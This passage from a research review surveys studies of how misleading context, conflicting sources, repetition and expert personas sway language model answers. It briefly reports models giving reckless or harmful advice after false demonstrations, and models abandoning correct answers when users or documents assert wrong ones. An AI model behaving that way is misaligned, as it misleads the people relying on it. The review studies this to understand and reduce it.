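Models also give wrong answers after true statements, and inferring that the author is unreliable can't explain those errors. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of true and false statements with 959 questions, each with two misleading contexts, one false and one true, that supported the same wrong answer. For example, if a question asked which film won an award in a given year, the false context named the wrong film as that year's winner, and the true context correctly named the same film as the winner in a different year.

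When given only the false statement, six instruction-tuned open models switched to the wrong answer on 75.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without context. The rate was 29.3% when they were given only the true statement. Both statements contain the wrong answer, so the 46-point difference isn't just due to that answer appearing in the prompt. The false statement is more misleading because it claims to answer the question. Only the models' own knowledge indicated that it was false, and they usually followed the prompt instead.

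The researchers then added a correct statement to each prompt. The true but misleading statement now led to the wrong option in only 0.9% of answers, while the false one still did so in 21.0%. With the false statement, the error rate was 38.1% when it came before the correct one and 3.9% when it came after. A prompt that contradicts itself gives the same evidence about its author in either order, so author inference doesn't explain the effect of order.

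Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, studied facts that models seem to know very well. In a pilot, Qwen3-30B answered each of 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts. With interfering context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%.

They suspected that a fact would hold up better if the model also knew related facts. To measure this, they calculated a score for each fact:

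neighbourhood consistency = (share of correct answers on the fact) × (geometric mean of the shares correct on related questions)

Four instruction-tuned models were tested, with milder interference, on facts they had answered perfectly or nearly perfectly. For Qwen3-30B, the other speakers' messages reduced accuracy by 17.6% on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8% on the 35% with the lowest. The other models showed similar differences. When all the other speakers gave the wrong answer, a single speaker who gave the right answer helped considerably.

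In some conditions, the speakers didn't answer the question and only stated true facts about the wrong candidate, for example about Leibniz if the answer was Newton. This also reduced accuracy, especially on facts with low scores, so the effect doesn't require false statements. Xu and colleagues therefore measure how easily context can displace an answer, which depends on prior knowledge and on what the prompt draws attention to.

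The researchers also taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 new facts and trained it to give the same answers with or without surrounding text. Its accuracy under interference averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% with the better of two ordinary training methods.

### MIST and SCOPE

A model could score well on such tests by ignoring all context. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, designed the MIST benchmark to detect this. It has 1,000 questions, each in four versions: without context, with a hint towards a wrong answer, with a hint towards the right answer, and with related text but no hint. The hints include forum replies, search results and answer keys. The main measure is the share of questions a model gets right without context but wrong with the misleading hint.

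The table gives accuracy in each condition, followed by that share.

| Model | No context | Misleading hint | Correct hint | No hint in text | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 86.1% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 84.7% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 96.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
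| Qwen3-4B, warned in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, after SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, warned in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

Across 23 models, misleading hints lowered accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points. The strongest models lost far less accuracy than the small ones, but general ability isn't the only factor. Two versions of Claude Opus were about equally accurate without context, yet misleading hints lowered one's accuracy more than the other's.

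SCOPE, the researchers' training method, collects questions that a model answers correctly by itself but gets wrong after a misleading hint. It then trains the model to prefer its correct response over the one it gave after the hint, weighting all four versions of the question equally. Unlike SCOPE, training only on the misleading version made Llama rely less on good hints too, and its accuracy with correct hints fell from 78.5% to 56.4%.

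On the main measure, SCOPE beats a simple warning in the prompt by only two points for Qwen and one for Llama. It also doesn't directly train the model to judge whether a hint is reliable, because the preferred response is the same in every version. A model could satisfy the training perfectly by solving each question without using the hint. But both models still did better with a correct hint than without one, so they hadn't learned to ignore context altogether.

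On MIST, the misleading hint always points to a wrong answer to the question that follows, so a model that copied the hint would give the same wrong answer as one that believed it. The benchmark is a useful measure of how easily context misleads models, but it can't show whether a false statement makes them doubt everything else its author writes.

### Following an apparent task

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the same eight bad answers either as demonstrations of how an assistant replies or as extracts from documents to consult. They then asked the model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, such as reckless or harmful advice.

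When the eight answers expressed false beliefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 16.4 percentage points more often after demonstrations than after documents. For Grok 4.1, the difference was 12.5 points. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference.

In the two susceptible models, the same false statements had different effects depending on whether the prompt was set up for the model to continue them. This fits the explanation that models follow an apparent task. It doesn't refute the persona hypothesis, because demonstrations suggest that the assistant is the unreliable author, while extracts suggest that someone else is. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the answers were factually correct, and a misinformed author wouldn't necessarily give reckless advice.

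A model's own mistakes can act as demonstrations too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) set the rate of errors in a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the error rate rose, even in larger models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that earlier errors can mislead models even on problems they usually solve. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a problem before any errors had almost no correlation with its accuracy after ten. This would happen if the models had classed themselves as unreliable authors, but they could also be continuing a pattern, because the earlier and later turns belong to the same task.

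### False statements on one subject, questions on another

A test that separates these explanations would use false statements about one subject and questions about another. For example, a base model could read ten sentences about capital cities. In the true version, Lisbon is the capital of Portugal and Athens is the capital of Greece. The false version swaps the cities, so both versions contain the same words in the same style. Each version then ends with an unfinished sentence about how long a goldfish can remember things.

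The page doesn't answer the question about goldfish, so the model has no wrong answer to copy. It also has no questions and answers that would suggest a task, and no user has expressed a view. If the false claims about capitals still make the true answer less probable, a much better explanation is that the model has inferred that the page's author is unreliable.

The researchers would also need a second arrangement in which the page ends after the capitals and the goldfish sentence opens a new page. Any effect that depends on a shared author should mostly disappear there. The result to look for is

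(T − F) on the same page − (T − F) after a page break

where T and F are the log-odds of the true answer after the true and the false capitals. A positive result means that false statements do more harm when the same author seems to be writing.

It would also matter which wrong answers become more probable. If the model is imitating a misinformed author, the popular belief that goldfish forget within seconds should become more probable. If the model had only become less confident, it would spread probability over all the wrong answers, including ones that nobody believes. If it had learned an abstract rule from the capitals, such as "swap the right answer for another", it would not particularly favor the popular misconception either. This check could also help distinguish the persona hypothesis from the simple version of truth tracking in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, which predicts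 lower confidence but no particular falsehood.

False statements are also more surprising than true ones, and surprise alone might disrupt a model. To test for this, a third version of the page could contain true facts to which the model assigns a low probability. How a false statement is presented also matters. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B with 25 false claims. Eighteen persisted when a question presupposed them, as in a question about the population of London, capital of France, but only three did when they were stated openly and the model was then asked for the truth.

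Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, show why experiments need a true but unrelated page for comparison. They asked five open models to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy, and matching true ones, after the models had read accounts of unrelated everyday activities. The accounts raised acceptance of the false claims by 14.22 percentage points more than acceptance of the true ones. This may be partly because the models already accepted about 89% of the true claims, which left less room for an increase. Still, a researcher who compared false context only with an empty prompt could find the same rise and wrongly attribute it to an unreliable author.

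Zheng and colleagues' experiment separates the subjects as needed, but its accounts weren't false. Liu and colleagues used false statements and unrelated questions, but their demonstrations had the same format as the test, and they tested chat models for misalignment instead of accuracy. Halawi and colleagues tested base models for accuracy, but only within a single task. Ravfogel and colleagues' false-prefix test also used the same kind of sentence throughout. The closest evidence for transfer between subjects may still be the demonstrations that made Alpaca more truthful on other TruthfulQA questions, but those had the same format and debunking tone as the correct answers.

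## Whether models favour credible sources when documents disagree

In most of the experiments with false context, a model would have had to infer from the text alone that its author was unreliable. A prompt can make this easier by naming the source of each claim. If a government registry and an anonymous social media account disagree, a model that has learned which sources to trust should give the registry's answer. Chatbots that search the web constantly have to make this kind of choice, because they receive conflicting pages along with the pages' addresses.

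### Invented facts from invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested models on invented sources and invented facts, because a model may already know a real fact or remember something about a real outlet. Its 7,440 pairs of conflicting records described 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities. The two records in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's eye colour. Each record was a plain table, so writing style couldn't influence which one the model chose. The sources were government agencies (such as the civil registry of an invented place), local newspapers, private individuals with ordinary names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

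The researchers asked 13 instruction-tuned open models which of the two values was correct, and measured how far naming the sources changed the answer:

source preference = P(A | records with sources) − P(A | records without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 52% when neither record has a source, and 64% when A comes from a registry and B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the 52% removes the effect of anything else that made the model favour A. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because many models favour the record in one position.

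All 13 models favoured a record with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

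Nothing in the prompt showed which record was right, so declining to answer would have been reasonable. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", the ranking persisted. Most models gave the new option little probability (0.2% for OLMo-2-7B), but Qwen2.5-14B gave it 56%.

Asking the models directly which source was more credible usually strengthened their preference, but in 38 of 195 comparisons it reversed a significant preference. The ratings that models give news outlets may therefore be a poor guide to which outlet's claims they repeat.

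### What repetition does to the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then presented models with one government record and a conflicting social media claim that appeared more than once. The table shows how much this changed the models' preference on average.

| Form of the social media claim | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| One record that names two accounts | 6.2 points |
| Two identical records from the same account | 30.0 points |
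| Two identical records from different accounts | 33.9 points |

The models kept their preference for the government when one record named two social media accounts, but every model switched to the social media answer when the record appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same account. Two sources that agree are better evidence than one source repeated, so a model that weighed its sources would respond mainly to the number of accounts. These models responded mainly to the repeated text, which looks more like the copying that researchers found after false demonstrations.

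A source's identity can affect a model's answer much less than repetition does. In Gemma-3-4B, attributing one claim to a government agency and the conflicting claim to a social media user moved the answer by 3.4 points, while repetition moved it by 33.2. Telling models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. Fine-tuning Gemma to give the same answer with and without the repeated record, and adding a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition to 7.2 points.

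### Real outlets and shops

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for preferences among real sources. The models compared two news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and chose which had higher journalistic standards. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed.

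These preferences also depended on the subject. In a similar test with research papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name was on health papers, but only 19% when it was on computer vision papers. This is sensible, and a single prestige ranking can't explain it.

The researchers also used articles on 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted with the names, so right-leaning articles did better under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it. However, the models were choosing which article to recommend, not which of two claims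 was true.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Source Preference in the Wild* that models' preferences for certain sites can override quality. They had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement and the model selected only one item. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the median model–task combination picked the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, the median was 2%. In a controlled test, models chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it was listed under a favoured shop's name.

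### Telling models to ignore unreliable sources

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) told models to discard untrustworthy documents. They used GPT-4o to write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of several sources, including the *New York Times*, Reddit, 4chan and a fan fiction site. Each document had a web address matching its supposed source, and the prompt also contained irrelevant web pages.

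The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer, so the model should decline to answer. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures. In the third, the model writes a factual summary from two documents and should leave out claims that appear only in the unreliable one. The table gives error rates with 4chan as the unreliable source. In the last two columns, the *New York Times* is the reliable source.

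| Model | Only 4chan has the answer | The two disagree | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 24.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 3.0% | 54.3% |

When the newspaper and 4chan disagreed, OpenAI's o3 almost always gave the newspaper's figure, yet it repeated 4chan's claim 99.2% of the time when it had no alternative. It could rank the sources, but a low rank didn't stop it from answering. The four models other than Llama included facts found only in the Reddit document in 57% to 87% of their summaries, though Reddit is at least sometimes right.

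Ahdritz and Kleiman report that every model could identify the better sources when asked about them separately. In one case, Gemini's reasoning included the point that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme from the story. Models that reason before answering generally did better, but size within a model family made little difference.

The researchers also paired 413 real articles from Reuters with articles on the same subjects from unreliable sites, and inserted a trivial contradiction, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Compared with the invented documents, error rates rose from 32.3% to 43.1% for Llama, from 20.3% to 28.8% for GPT-4o, and from 9.3% to 24.0% for Gemini. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the real articles were harder to tell apart because their styles were similar. If so, the models had been relying partly on style even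 though the prompt gave them the source.

Gemini did better than its score suggests, because the test counts declining to answer as an error. It declined 22% of the time and gave a wrong answer about 2% of the time.

Apparent authority also affects systems that search the web and write reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), such systems adopted misleading claims at an average rate of 61.0% from high-authority sources and 46.2% from low-authority ones. Format had a larger effect. The rate was 61.0% for claims presented as research papers and 37.5% for those presented as posts.

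*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that four models moved further towards clearly false claims as the named source became more prestigious, up to the World Health Organization. But more prestigious sources moved the models further away from absolutist claims, perhaps because these sounded unlike anything the organisation would publish.

### A rigorous-looking estimate

In real disagreements, sources usually give reasons, and these compete with their reputations. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed models a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The researchers varied how an analyst presented one of the estimates and measured its influence as

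influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the others average 82%, the analyst argues for 49% and the model settles on 60%, the analyst's influence is 22/33, or about 0.67.

Some versions gave a plausible method with valid statistics, and others gave the same method with impossible ones. In the retention thread, for example, the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts, when a sample of that size should give roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. The table shows the analyst's influence when nobody else agreed, and how often each model identified the retention error when it reviewed the claim by itself.

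| Model | Influence, valid statistics | Influence, impossible statistics | Retention error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 95% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 100% |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect the false statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources. But the influence figures average over all three subjects, and the models mostly failed to detect the advertising error, which none identified more than 23% of the time even in isolation. In the retention thread, where the error was easiest to see, some models did give the analyst less weight. For Sonnet, the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence fell from 66% with valid statistics to 44% with impossible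 ones, still well above the 24% for a bare claim.

A sound method with valid statistics raised the analyst's influence by 0.445 on average compared with a bare claim. Disclosing conflicts of interest changed it by only 0.018, and presenting the head of the team as senior had no effect.

The cues about the source were weak in this experiment, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. The "senior" version differed only in mentioning an important meeting. Some of the supposed conflicts of interest were really track records, and one would make the source more credible, because the disease analyst noted that the same model had predicted an earlier surge two weeks before official surveillance detected it. The experiment is good evidence that models respond to the appearance of rigour, but weak evidence that they ignore who is speaking.

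### Users, documents and the model's own knowledge

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their later versions. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and mathematics, and added claims from a user, a document or both. The wording was otherwise the same for the two sources.

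They used the answers to estimate how much a correct claim from each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For the base version of Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, a user's claim multiplied the odds by 10.0 and a document's by 7.8, a ratio of 1.28. A ratio above 1 means the model relies more on users, and below 1 means it relies more on documents. The table gives this ratio for three base models and their later versions.

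| Model | Common sense, base | Common sense, later | Mathematics, base | Mathematics, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.28 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B, without extended reasoning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Across the Llama family, the average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 after later training, changing a slight preference for users into one for documents. In the Qwen3 family it fell from 0.95 to 0.84, although Qwen3 8B's ratio rose on mathematics. The two sources had almost equal influence when the claims included details specific to the question, so the source label seems to matter mainly when a claim lacks such details.

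The models were also bad at telling right claims from wrong ones. Depending on the dataset and source, they kept an average of only 31% to 41% of their correct answers when a wrong claim contradicted them, but accepted 78% to 90% of valid corrections. Before Li and colleagues fine-tuned them, the chat models Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B gave up 82% and 75% of their correct answers, respectively. Fine-tuning on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting claims reduced Qwen's figure to 33%, but also reduced its acceptance of valid corrections from 92% to 65%.

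### How much of this comes from pretraining

The ranking in *Whose Facts Win?* can't come from memorised facts about particular outlets, because the outlets don't exist. Models could have learned from web text that official registries are usually right. They could also have learned to prefer official sources during instruction training, which all 13 models had received.

Song and colleagues show that later training can easily create a preference. They fine-tuned three models on 5,000 pairs of responses that recommended different products, training each model to prefer the response with the better product. In one version, the better product was labelled with the name of one invented shop in 80% of the pairs. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product over an equally good one 70% to 75% of the time, compared with about 50% before. If the people who rate chatbot answers tend to reward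 those that follow official sources, ordinary preference training could produce the same ranking Schuster and colleagues found.

Khan and colleagues found that two models built on the same Llama base had markedly different preferences after different later training. They also searched ten pretraining collections for documents in which an outlet's name appears with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't explain the models' rankings, since Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. This is weak evidence against the preferences coming from pretraining, because the counts may include pages that criticise an outlet's standards.

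Few of the tests on base models involve named sources. In those by Yao and colleagues, base models made little use of a speaker's stated record. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. All four base models were most susceptible to misinformation in text assigned to the assistant, while three of the tuned versions were more susceptible when it came from the user. This result and the comparison by Li and colleagues both suggest that later training can change which sources a model follows most readily.

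Pradhan and Goley tested OLMo 3 at four stages of its later training and found that rigorous presentation had a large effect at every stage. They didn't test the base model, so the effect could have arisen in pretraining or in the first round of instruction training.

None of these base-model comparisons tests a government agency against a newspaper or a social media account. That experiment would be easy to run, because Schuster and colleagues' measure needs only the probabilities of two answer letters, and the OLMo-2 models they tested have public base versions. If the ranking appeared in the base versions, pretraining would be the likely source. Researchers could then give two base models the same instruction training and see whether their preferences stayed different. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used OLMo and T5 models to separate the effects of pretraining and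 finetuning on cognitive biases.

Even if a base model clearly ranks some kinds of source above others, the ranking could come from the sources' reputations rather than from how often they were right. The same may be true of models' ratings of news outlets. To tell which explanation is correct, researchers would have to pretrain a model on text in which a source with a good reputation was often wrong, then test whether the model still favoured that source.

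## Whether naming an expert or a trusted source improves accuracy

In the tests with conflicting documents, the prompt contained each source's claims. A prompt can also name a source without giving its claims, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. If a model has a usable notion of a reliable author, naming one should make its answers more accurate.

Prompts commonly name an expert or trusted source in one of three ways. An expert prompt gives the model a role, as in "You are an expert in law". Other prompts present the answers as the work of a particular author, such as a professor, so that the model continues as that author would. An "according to" prompt asks for information from a trusted collection, such as Wikipedia. An expert prompt can only improve accuracy if the model associates expertise with correct answers. A model could follow an "according to" prompt by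 recalling how Wikipedia articles are worded, even if it has learned nothing about their accuracy.

### The professor and the blogger

Lin and colleagues tried a "Professor Smith" prompt with TruthfulQA. In it, the professor must research each answer, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The prompt then includes the same six ordinary questions and answers as the default prompt. The table gives results for the largest GPT-3 with this prompt and five others.

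| Prompt | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Six ordinary questions and answers (default) | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| Blog post by "Alex9137" | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Online chat between two users | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| Answers from a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |

The professor prompt mostly replaced false answers with evasions, which its instructions encourage. The anonymous blogger prompt produced answers that were both true and informative at least as often as the professor prompt did.

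The conspiracy prompt reduced GPT-3's share of true and informative answers from 18.2% to 10.9%. Lin and colleagues report that the choice of prompt had no significant effect on this measure, but the fall is too large to be chance on 817 questions. The prompt consists of three sample answers on topics such as satanic elites and energy healing, so GPT-3 may have continued the pattern without inferring anything about how reliable the prompt's author was.

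A LessWrong post, *trying out prompt engineering on truthfulqa*, describes a small rerun on text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. On 200 of the TruthfulQA questions, helpful prompts, including one that started the answer with "According to", barely raised the share of true and informative answers, while harmful prompts lowered it. One harmful prompt asked for a misleading answer. When asked what "AD" means, the model replied "After Death" and then explained that this was misleading because the letters stand for "Anno Domini", so it evidently had the right answer available.

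### Experts made to order

For some time, the main evidence for expert prompts came from *ExpertPrompting*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-3.5 write a detailed description of the ideal expert for each request, such as a physicist specialising in atomic structure, and then answer with that description in the prompt. GPT-4 judged the expert-prompted answer better than an ordinary one for 48.5% of 500 requests, and the ordinary answer better for 23%.

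This comparison measures which answers GPT-4 preferred, not how often they were correct. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108 across all 52,000 requests. The researchers did remove openings such as "As a physicist", so GPT-4 wasn't simply favoring answers that claimed expertise.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 750 reasoning questions that they had checked by hand. Expert prompts raised accuracy by an average of 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). However, these questions may have been poorly suited to detecting improvement. Telling models to think step by step, which had produced large gains in earlier studies, made no difference either, even for GPT-3.5, which often didn't reason step by step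 unless told to.

### Quoting Wikipedia

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tested whether a prompt can make a model draw more on a trusted collection. Their measure, the QUIP-Score, is the share of an answer that appears word for word in that collection:

QUIP = (25-character sequences in the answer that also appear in the collection) / (all 25-character sequences in the answer)

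The sequences overlap and are each about five words long. Wikipedia articles score 99.9% against Wikipedia, while random documents from the Pile score about 17%.

Weller and colleagues had ChatGPT answer short factual questions and then explain each answer, and they calculated the score on the explanation. The table shows some of the instructions they added, with results on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries) and TriviaQA.

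| Instruction | Overlap with Wikipedia, Natural Questions | Correct, Natural Questions | Correct, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% | 77.8% |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3% | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| Use only what can be attributed to Wikipedia | 37.0% | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| Use information from Wikipedia | 35.3% | 32.9% | 76.3% |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% |
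| Use information from GitHub | 28.2% | 32.4% | 74.3% |
| "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident" | 33.0% | 30.2% | 73.2% |
| "Here's a direct quote" from Wikipedia | 33.8% | 27.6% | 70.1% |

The instructions naming Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub are the most useful to compare because they differ only in the name. Replacing Wikipedia with Reddit cut the overlap by a quarter, but accuracy fell by only 1.3 points on one set of questions and 0.5 on the other. ChatGPT had clearly learned how the sources differ in wording, but if it had also learned that Reddit is less reliable, that hardly affected the accuracy of its answers.

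The last two rows show that overlap and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Claiming to quote Wikipedia directly raised the overlap by a point but lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by five to eight points.

That can happen because familiar phrasing raises the score wherever it occurs. For example, the false sentence "Toronto is the capital and largest city of Canada" contains 25 sequences of 25 characters, and 12 of them fall entirely within the stock phrase "is the capital and largest city of", counting the spaces around it. Since Wikipedia uses that phrase for many other cities, the sentence would score at least 48%, well above the average for any prompt in the table.

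Weller and colleagues found that answers with very high overlap scores contained fewer fabrications. They checked 50 answers by hand from each quarter of the scale and found fabrications in 20%, 22%, 12% and 6% of them, from the lowest quarter to the highest. But the prompts raised the average score from about 33% to at most 37%, which is still in the second quarter, where fabrications were most common. The correlation may also exist because overlap was higher for questions about entities that often appear together in the training data, which models tend to know more about anyway.

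Other results were more favourable. With text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, the strictest Wikipedia instruction improved accuracy on Natural Questions by about a fifth in relative terms, and on TriviaQA by about 5%. Asking ChatGPT to follow the US tax code raised its accuracy on tax cases from 52% to 55%, and asking it to follow PubMed, a database of medical research, raised its accuracy on PubMedQA from 48.2% to 49.6%. Weller and colleagues didn't test whether naming a less reliable source would help as much, so the names may have contributed little to these gains.

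The effect on quoting also seems to depend on whether a model was trained to follow instructions after pretraining. The Wikipedia instruction roughly doubled the overlap for FLAN-T5, which had this training, but made little difference for a version of T5 without it. T5 may have associations with Wikipedia that an instruction can't bring out because the model wasn't trained to follow instructions.

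### Personas in system prompts

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of giving models roles in prompts. Its later version tests nine instruction-tuned open models from four families with 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. The roles include occupations, such as lawyer and ecologist, and relationships, such as mother and friend.

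None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy compared with no role, and some lowered it. Most made no significant difference. Two Qwen2.5 models were insensitive to all the roles, while Llama-3-70B did worse with quite a few. Roles that matched the question's subject, such as a lawyer for a legal question, beat those that didn't by only 0.4 percentage points. Telling a model that it was talking to a lawyer worked slightly better than telling it that it was a lawyer, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from adopting the lawyer's knowledge.

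Accuracy improved considerably when Zheng and colleagues chose the best of 162 roles for each question after seeing which answers were correct. They treat this result as an upper bound on what roles could achieve, but with 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question, some roles will lead to the right answer by luck. None of their methods for choosing a role in advance did much better than choosing at random.

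*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found somewhat more benefit. The study gave nine instruction-tuned open models 27 tasks, mostly in mathematics, reasoning and exam subjects, and also TruthfulQA, for which one of the roles was an expert in fact-checking. Depending on the model and the type of expert, giving the model an expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when the role was fairly specific, such as an expert in ancient history. But with very specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

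They also varied the role's education, from "uneducated" to graduate level. Each step up added 0.7 points on average, or about 3.5 points over the whole range, although the graduate role didn't fit the trend. The largest Llama and Gemma models usually followed the expected order, while the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly didn't.

However, irrelevant details also lower accuracy. The researchers told models that their name was Gustavo or that their favourite colour was green, and accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure is for the worst of several names or colours, so it overstates the typical effect, but the average effect was also significantly negative. A drop in accuracy after "You are uneducated" is therefore evidence about reliability only if it is larger than the drop after a favourite colour. For a similar reason, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*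 (2024) uses 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as control roles, to show how much answers vary with wording alone.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that expert roles can reduce accuracy. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given the role of a mathematician. Models trained most heavily to follow system prompts lost the most accuracy.

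Hu and colleagues suggest that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts. They didn't test this directly, but it fits their other results. Expert roles improved scores for writing, role-play and extracting information, where format and tone matter more. In two models trained on the output of a reasoning model, almost any role helped with reasoning and coding, and the matching expert was no better than a random one. The models tested include older open ones such as Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is uncertain.

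A role can also describe the person asking. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that models were less accurate on two sets of factual questions when the user seemed sceptical, credulous or adversarial.

### Why an expert role might not help

The persona hypothesis seems to predict that giving a model an expert role should improve its accuracy, but expert roles mostly don't help. One possible explanation is that instruction training already makes the model likely to write as a truthful author. In the earlier example of the mixture formula, the model stated a true claim 78% of the time, so an expert prompt could add up to 17 points before reaching the reliable authors' 95%. If instruction training has raised the chance of a reliable author from 80% to 98%, the model already states the claim 93% of the time, and the prompt can add less than two points. A prompt that lowered the chance of a reliable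 author to 50% would still reduce the model's accuracy by about 41 points.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the activations of chat models in their default role with their activations in many other roles. The default was closest to roles such as consultant, analyst and generalist, and furthest from roles such as hermit, ghost and whale. Telling a chat model to act as a consultant may therefore do little to improve its accuracy, because it already resembles one. This evidence is indirect, since the study measured character rather than accuracy.

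The role may instead change only the style of the answer. We would expect this on the frequency view, since text by experts has a recognisable vocabulary whether or not it is correct. The longer answers in *ExpertPrompting* fit this explanation, as does the gap between overlap and accuracy in the Wikipedia tests. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles barely changed average ratings on advice questions (4.387 against 4.376 without a role) and lowered them on conceptual questions (4.330 against 4.435). The roles often added terminology and hedging, which made answers seem more expert but harder to read.

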